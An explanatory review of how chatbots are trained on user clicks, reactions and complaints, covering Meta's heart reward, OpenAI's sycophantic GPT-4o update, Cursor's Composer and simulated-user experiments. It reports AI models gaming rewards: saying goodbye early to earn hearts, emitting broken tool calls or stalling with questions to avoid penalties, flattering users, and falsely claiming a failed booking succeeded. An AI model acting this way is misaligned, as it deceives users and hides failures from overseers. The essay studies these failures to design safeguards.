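The win margins are probably too high. Crowdworkers judged 100 pairs for each signal, and the researchers then added another 100 only for the more promising signals, which tends to preserve lucky early results. Part of the improvement also came from having several candidates to choose from. Against the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability, the margin fell from 12 to 7.5 points for long replies and from 9.5 to 4 for joyful ones.

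Behaviour isn't automatically better preference data than an opinion. An eBay shopper's query described what the shopper wanted, but a long reply to a chatbot may come from someone who is enjoying the conversation, is angry, or has to explain the request again. In the spreadsheet exchange, a formula that works may get no reply, so rewarding replies would favour the broken one.

Joy is a safer reward here, but Pang and colleagues warn that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day. They also limited the harm by leaving out responses that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, which raised the win margin to about 16 points for long replies and about 17 for joyful ones. A company could therefore reward engagement and block bad responses with a separate filter, although this result comes from removing responses afterwards,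 not from training a bot with the filter.

Pang and colleagues deliberately used no button feedback, so they can't tell whether thumbs ratings would have worked better. The data would probably have allowed a comparison, since 3.1 million responses would have received about 150,000 thumbs ratings at the click rates published for BlenderBot.

### Polarity and content in users' complaints

In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a model to favour responses that users had praised in their messages and to avoid ones they had complained about, and reported an improvement. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that this approach could make a model worse.

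The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the usefulness of polarity depends on what users were reacting to. Much of the praise in LMSYS followed jailbreaks, and Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints partly because prompts that led to praise were often of poor quality. Both teams also relied on logs from older chatbots. A response that pleased a user in 2023 may make a stronger model worse if that model learns to copy it. Whether training on polarity helps may therefore depend on how good the model already is, which conversations it learns from and how accurate the labels are. The teams did not vary these factors one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain.

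Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint provides useful information beyond its polarity. They took 1,000 complaints from LMSYS and 1,000 from WildChat, and had a stronger model answer each original request twice, once after seeing the old response and the complaint, and once after seeing only the request. A reward model compared the answers, sometimes with access to the complaint and sometimes without. The table gives the results for LMSYS.

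| Comparison | Wins for the first answer if the judge saw the complaint | Wins if it saw only the request |
|---|---|---|
| New answer written without the complaint, against the original | 81% | 86% |
| New answer written with the complaint, against the original | 89% | 61% |
| New answer with the complaint, against new answer without it | 48% | 19% |
| Original chatbot's next response, against its first | 58% | 25% |

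Most of the improvement came from using a stronger model. When the judge saw the complaint but the model didn't, the model's new answers still beat the originals 81% of the time. Showing the model the complaint raised this to 89%, but in a direct comparison the two kinds of new answer were about equal. If the judge saw only the original request, the answers written with the complaint usually lost.

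The spreadsheet exchange suggests why, since a formula with monthly totals looks needlessly complicated to a judge who sees only the first message. The judge was itself a reward model, so its biases may have exaggerated the effect.

When Liu and colleagues trained models on these answers, the content of complaints helped on MT-Bench, a set of short test questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. This may be because short questions omit details, so a model does better if it has learned what users commonly ask for next. Long questions already include most of their conditions, and adding more may make the answers worse. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

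A developer could test this explanation by separating complaints about faults anyone would notice, such as an Excel error, from complaints about conditions the user added later. If training on the first group helped with both long and short questions, the added conditions would be the likely cause of the problem.

### What each experiment held equal

An experiment that changes only the signal would use the same responses, number of labels and training method for each source. The table shows how closely these experiments met those conditions.

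| Experiment | Signals compared | Same responses? | Same number of labels? | Same training method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Votes, sentiment and other cues | Same conversations | No, votes were rare | Yes |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2020 | Votes, sentiment and other cues | Same conversations | No, votes were rare | Yes |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Star ratings and search queries | No | No | No |
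| Xu and colleagues | Ratings, comments and corrections | Yes, but only faulty responses got comments | No | No |
| Pang and colleagues | Length and feeling of replies | Same conversations | Roughly | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, tests of content | Answers written with and without the complaint | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues are not in the table because they used only users' messages as feedback.

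None of these experiments compares clicks with users' own messages on the same responses from a current model. Xu and colleagues come closest, but their crowdworkers wrote comments on request, and the bots date from 2022. The bots that Jaques and colleagues trained on votes and sentiment had fewer than 100 million parameters. Liu and colleagues' comparison is the best controlled but does not include clicks.

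A company with a large chatbot could run the missing experiment on logs that match thumbs ratings with the user's next message. OpenAI has already matched about 60,000 ratings this way. The company could train one reward model on the ratings, a second on labels derived from the messages and a third on both, using the same responses each time. It could then test all three on ratings from a random sample of users, because people who both click and write may not be typical.

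That comparison would show which label is more useful per response. To learn which source is more useful overall, the company would have to retrain the models, one on all its clicks and the other on all its messages. If messages did worse in the first comparison but better in the second, their greater number would have made up for their errors.

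## How companies have rewarded models with clicks and messages

A company that has trained one reward model on annotators' choices and another on clicks still has to decide how much each should count when it trains its chatbot. A simple method is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

total reward = main weight × main score + click weight × click score

### How the weights pick the winner

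In the earlier example, a user insists that sales rose in March, although one large order appears twice in the sheet. A candid answer points out the duplicate. It scores 1.0 on the main reward, which comes from annotators' choices, and 0.2 on clicks. An agreeable answer congratulates the user and mentions the duplicate only in its last line. It scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.9 on clicks. The table shows each answer's total when the main reward has a weight of 1 (all the figures are invented).

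| Click weight | Candid answer | Agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.87 |
| 0.57 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 1.32 |

The agreeable answer loses 0.4 on the main reward and gains 0.7 on clicks, so it scores higher overall once the click weight exceeds 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. Training would then make the chatbot more likely to congratulate users and less likely to correct them.

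The threshold varies between pairs of answers. If the agreeable answer lost only 0.1 on the main reward, it would win at any click weight above about 0.14. Even a small click weight therefore changes which answer wins in some close comparisons.

The threshold also moves when the company changes the main weight. With a click weight of 0.4 and a main weight of 1, the candid answer wins by 1.08 to 0.96. If engineers cut the main weight to 0.6 to make room for other rewards, the agreeable answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the click weight hasn't changed.

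### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, which trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once. It tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into a single model. According to OpenAI, one such combination made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

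The update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the effect of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the combined model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests and in A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Staff called this version HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

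Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but accounts differ on how specific their doubts were. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test that could have settled the question, and the company decided to launch because users in the A/B test had responded well.

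The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both had the same bias. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people use the product. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test even if it gets them through flattery.

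### How strong is the case against the thumbs reward?

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift and that several changes may have contributed. It also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

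In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's simpler account, teams at OpenAI examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This supports the case against user feedback, but it doesn't show that the new thumbs reward alone would have caused the problem.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. Some of the sycophancy therefore came before the April changes. Thumbs ratings may still have influenced the March version in some other form, because OpenAI described them in its first explanation as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models.

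OpenAI could have tested the effect of the thumbs reward directly by retraining the April model without it and comparing the two versions on sycophancy. It could also have trained all eight combinations of the three changes it named. Its published account reports no such comparison. The evidence makes it likely that the thumbs reward contributed to the sycophancy, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

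### What OpenAI has said since

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality even when A/B results looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI also said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction carries heavy weight. In August 2025, it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It has not said in any of these statements how much weight it now gives thumbs ratings.

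OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, to reduce sycophancy, the company scored responses for it using conversations like those in ChatGPT and included the score as a reward in training. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.5 on the agreeable answer would raise the click weight needed for that answer to win from 0.57 to about 1.29.

| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) |
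|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In preliminary A/B tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5's main model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI doesn't say whether it scored responses in these tests with the same method it used in training. If it did, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid what that method detects, and other forms of sycophancy may have declined less.

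OpenAI still trains on user behaviour elsewhere in the product. GPT-5 launched with a router that chose which model answered each message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. A biased signal could make the router choose the wrong model, but it wouldn't directly teach the models to flatter users.

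OpenAI also uses messages to find problems. Besides the Interaction Quality classifier, which labels users' next messages, it has a system that infers negative feedback when a user writes something like "no, that's wrong". ZenML's *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026), a summary of a talk about that system, says these inferred labels doubled or tripled the amount of feedback. Staff use the labels to see which complaints are growing and to open bug reports. This is a sensible first use for noisy labels, because a person can read the conversations behind a cluster of complaints before anyone changes the model. The summary doesn't say that the labels serve as a reward.

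The pressure to please users continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 colder than its predecessor. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A reward or test that reduces flattery may also lower users' approval, so a company needs to decide in advance how much approval it is willing to lose.

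### Meta's heart reactions

Meta has published a fuller account of training on clicks. Han and colleagues' paper describes the reward, the weights and the results of a live test, so readers can see what improved and what got worse with each increase in weight.

Han and colleagues compared users' reactions on their first day with the Meta AI chatbot with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. A 10-point rise in the percentage of heart reactions went with 8% higher odds of returning, while the same rise went with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on that first day, but people who already like a product may both react warmly and return, so the figures don't show that earning more hearts would bring users back.

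They then trained a small Llama model on a million examples to predict which responses would receive hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message and the response. Because hearts were rare, the researchers increased the share of examples with hearts to 10%. The trained model ranked a response that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time.

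The reward model could also predict how users would react to a chatbot as a whole. The researchers had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and used the reward model to score the answers. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in heart reactions when real users had tried those versions. A reward model trained on clicks can therefore be useful for testing new versions, even if a company never uses it to train a chatbot.

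The heart model had the same weaknesses as the clicks. It gave low scores to some proper refusals, and using a safety classifier to remove examples helped only a little. It was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues used the reward models trained on annotators' pairwise choices for helpfulness and safety.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and differed only in the weight on hearts. During training, the model generated four responses to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Each version then answered about a million prompts from real users.

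| | No heart reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million responses | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the aggressive one. The larger gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller gain is less certain because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though some users probably sent several.

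The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with about 5% for the moderate version. Its responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A company whose customers mostly ask for formulas would probably see a smaller gain and might see the same drop in helpfulness.

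The reward hacking arose because people often gave a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as others to get one. A model could then earn a higher score by saying goodbye early. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one trained without them, so the moderate weight reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

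Goodbyes probably explain only a small part of the gain in hearts. The aggressive version produced about 20,800 more responses with "bye" per million than the version without the heart reward. If each had twice the usual 0.1% chance of a heart, they would add about 21 hearts, but the actual gain was about 280. The warmer tone may explain most of the rest. Removing only the goodbyes would have fixed the most visible exploit but left the main effect of the reward in place.

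It is unclear whether that main effect was good for users. Some may have enjoyed a friendlier chatbot, which is a benefit in casual conversation. But the live test measured the same reaction that the training rewarded, and Han and colleagues do not report whether users of the new versions came back more often. They list retention and trust as signals to try in future.

They also suggest combining the rewards differently, by counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high enough. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so a goodbye could earn a high heart score without also having to earn a high helpfulness score. In the March sales example, a minimum of 0.8 on the main reward would exclude the agreeable answer however much weight clicks had.

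### Cursor's coding model

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, trains on what programmers do after the assistant responds. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company applied this to Composer, its own coding model. Cursor turns the editor's records of users' responses into rewards and uses them to update the model. If the new version shows no serious losses on a set of tests, Cursor releases it to users and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours.

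Speed matters because users should be reacting to the model that Cursor is training. If a model has changed a lot since the logs were recorded, users' complaints may concern mistakes it no longer makes. Jackson and colleagues say that old data would also increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress.

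The company tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test and reported three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The assistant's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are modest gains. The post doesn't say whether the percentages are relative, but if they are, and 10% of responses had previously led to a dissatisfied follow-up, the new share would be about 9.7%. It doesn't give a sample size or margin of error either. The new version was also faster, which may have pleased users regardless of the quality of its code.

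Both user measures reflect usefulness better than a heart reaction does. A programmer who keeps an edit has not found it bad enough to remove, and has no reason to keep it out of politeness. But code can stay in a project with a bug that nobody has noticed. Most users currently react within an hour of an edit, which is too soon for many bugs to appear.

Cursor doesn't publish the full reward, so these measures may not be the ones it trains on. Replying to a feature request on its forum, *Train on anonymized “successful user-correction” events*, the company gave a rough list of what it uses for both training and testing: accepted and rejected edits, follow-up behaviour and explicit feedback. It called the user's proposal to label corrections as a separate kind of event an interesting idea, which suggests that Cursor did not yet do so.

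### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned two exploits, both involving responses that the reward failed to penalize. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor discarded examples in which Composer wrote an invalid command, so those examples never earned a negative reward. As a result, the model began to write invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

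Suppose Cursor's model Composer has a 20% chance of completing a hard task, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. An honest attempt then averages −0.6, while a broken tool call gets 0. Training makes honest attempts less likely each time they fail but doesn't penalize broken tool calls, so broken calls make up a growing share of the responses. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples. If each broken call got −1, an honest attempt would have a higher average reward.

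The second exploit was harder to spot because asking a clarifying question is sometimes the right behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so the model could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question and putting off a risky change. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too often, and the share of responses with edits kept falling. Staff noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the share, but they do not say exactly how.

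The same thing could happen with a chatbot that writes spreadsheet formulas. If a company collects ratings only on answers that contain a formula, the chatbot may learn to ask "Which version of Excel do you use?" before every hard formula. Penalizing every question would be a poor fix, because some users do need to be asked. The company could instead reward each question based on the result of the whole exchange, so that a useful question gets part of the reward for the formula that follows.

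Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real, because people trying to finish their work notice when the model cheats. They compare each exploit to a bug report. The argument is reasonable for code that fails to run, but weaker for flattery, which users may reward for weeks, and for errors users can't see. It also assumes that the reward measures what users want, and an exploit is evidence that it may not.

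Frequent updates let Cursor release a fix within hours, but if a problem takes a week to show up, the model will have been updated more than 30 times by then. A company that updates this often needs automatic counts of behaviours such as edits, questions and failed commands. It should compare these counts with those for a version from weeks ago as well as the previous one, because small changes between successive versions could otherwise add up unnoticed.

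### When only a few users reward bad answers

Average ratings can also hide a problem that affects few people. Suppose 98 of 100 users give +1 to candid advice and −1 to empty reassurance, while the other two do the reverse. A chatbot that is candid with everyone scores a total of 96, and one that reassures everyone scores −96. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart scores 100 by reassuring only the two users who reward it. Its average rating is slightly higher than the candid chatbot's, but the two people who most need candid advice no longer get it.

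In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot with a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings with a version of KTO, had it talk to more simulated users and repeated the process. In some conversations about personal problems, only 2% of users rewarded support for a harmful choice. The chatbot learned to give those users that support while still behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else.

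The model used clues in the text to infer what kind of user it was talking to. The effect remained when the researchers no longer described the susceptible users as gullible. Training only raised the probability of responses that had earned a thumbs up, but whatever distinguished these users helped to predict which responses those were, so the model learned to use it without being instructed to look for such people.

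Another of their settings resembles Cursor's first exploit. The chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A user who rates the chatbot before reaching the airport doesn't yet know the claim is false, so the rating can't penalize it.

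Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language did not reliably reveal the damage. Many of the trained models did no worse on them than before, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores didn't differ from the original's. This makes sense because a test without the clues won't trigger the behaviour.

Two remedies worked only in part. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, although they improved scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about success and began to talk users out of booking, which was a less obvious way to avoid a bad rating and harder to detect.

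Users are more exposed to this problem than paid annotators. An annotator usually compares answers to someone else's prompt, so the model has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A user reveals a good deal in the conversation, and a chatbot with memory may have much more information about them. Williams and colleagues think annotators can still be misled, but mainly by tricks that work on people in general.

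The experiment had no real users, and the researchers chose some of the simulated users' reactions so that bad answers would be rewarded. It shows that training can teach a model to find users who reward bad answers, if they exist and leave clues, but not how many there are. The models are also old and small, although the problem also appeared in a larger model with 27 billion parameters.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports later experiments on real people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They covered public policy, finance and health, and measured changes in what participants believed and did. Such experiments can show whether a model is able to manipulate people, but not whether training on users' approval would make it do so. That was the main question Williams and colleagues raised, and it is still open.

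The number of people at risk could be large even if their share is small. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. A random sample of 1,000 users would usually contain one such person or none, so an A/B test of that size couldn't show how a new reward affected them.

### Safeguards these cases support

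The first is to cap the influence of clicks. Meta's results support a small click weight, since the moderate version lost far less helpfulness than the aggressive one. But capping the click weight alone isn't enough. As the March sales example showed, a click weight of 0.4 can be safe or unsafe depending on the main weight, and rescaling either score has the same effect as changing its weight.

Before training, a company can measure the click reward's influence by taking, for example, 1,000 prompts with several responses each and counting how often adding the reward changes which response scores highest. If the top response changes on 30 prompts, someone can read those 30 and see whether the new top responses are better or only warmer. The company should repeat this whenever it adds or reweights another reward. A minimum helpfulness score, as Han and colleagues propose, also limits the damage,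 but only from faults that the helpfulness model can detect.

Sycophancy also needs its own test, with a pass mark set before anyone sees the A/B results. Otherwise, favourable results can outweigh other concerns, as they did when OpenAI gave users' good response to the April update more weight than its testers' unease. The test should include users who are right as well as users who are wrong, since a chatbot could otherwise pass by disagreeing with everyone.

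The results of Williams and colleagues suggest two additions to such a test. The prompts should resemble the conversations that supplied the clicks, including any memory the chatbot has of the user. The company should also report results separately for people who seem distressed, dependent or easily led, because an average over all users could hide that the model fails completely with a few of them. The company may need outside help with these cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65–80%.

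Besides asking for second ratings, the company could check delayed outcomes, such as whether a formula is still in the sheet a week later. Jackson and colleagues expect coding assistants to work on longer tasks, so that users judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Users would then react less often, but each reaction should be more informative.

Return visits are a poor delayed outcome on their own. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o did better on both daily returns and preferences, so a company that replaced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with retention might have released it with even more confidence. People return to a chatbot because it is useful, but also because it flatters them or they depend on it. Han and colleagues add that retention is hard to predict from individual responses, which is another reason to use it as a check and not a reward.

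The last safeguard is to check which behaviors the reward favors. A company can list everything its chatbot might do with a request, such as answer, refuse, ask a question, fail or end the conversation, and write down the reward for each. Such a list would have shown Cursor that it had not assigned a reward to broken tool calls. Meta could have found its goodbye problem by comparing how often users gave hearts to responses with and without "bye".

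OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company used this kind of comparison after its models began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. Staff compared responses to the same tasks with and without these words, and found that one reward scored the responses with them higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. That reward came from a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and had nothing to do with clicks. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins.

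The habit had also spread to responses where the reward never applied, possibly because OpenAI had reused some of the model's own writing as training examples. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5, which kept the habit. A company that finds a fault in a click reward should also search its stored training examples for its effects, since correcting the reward won't remove what earlier models wrote.
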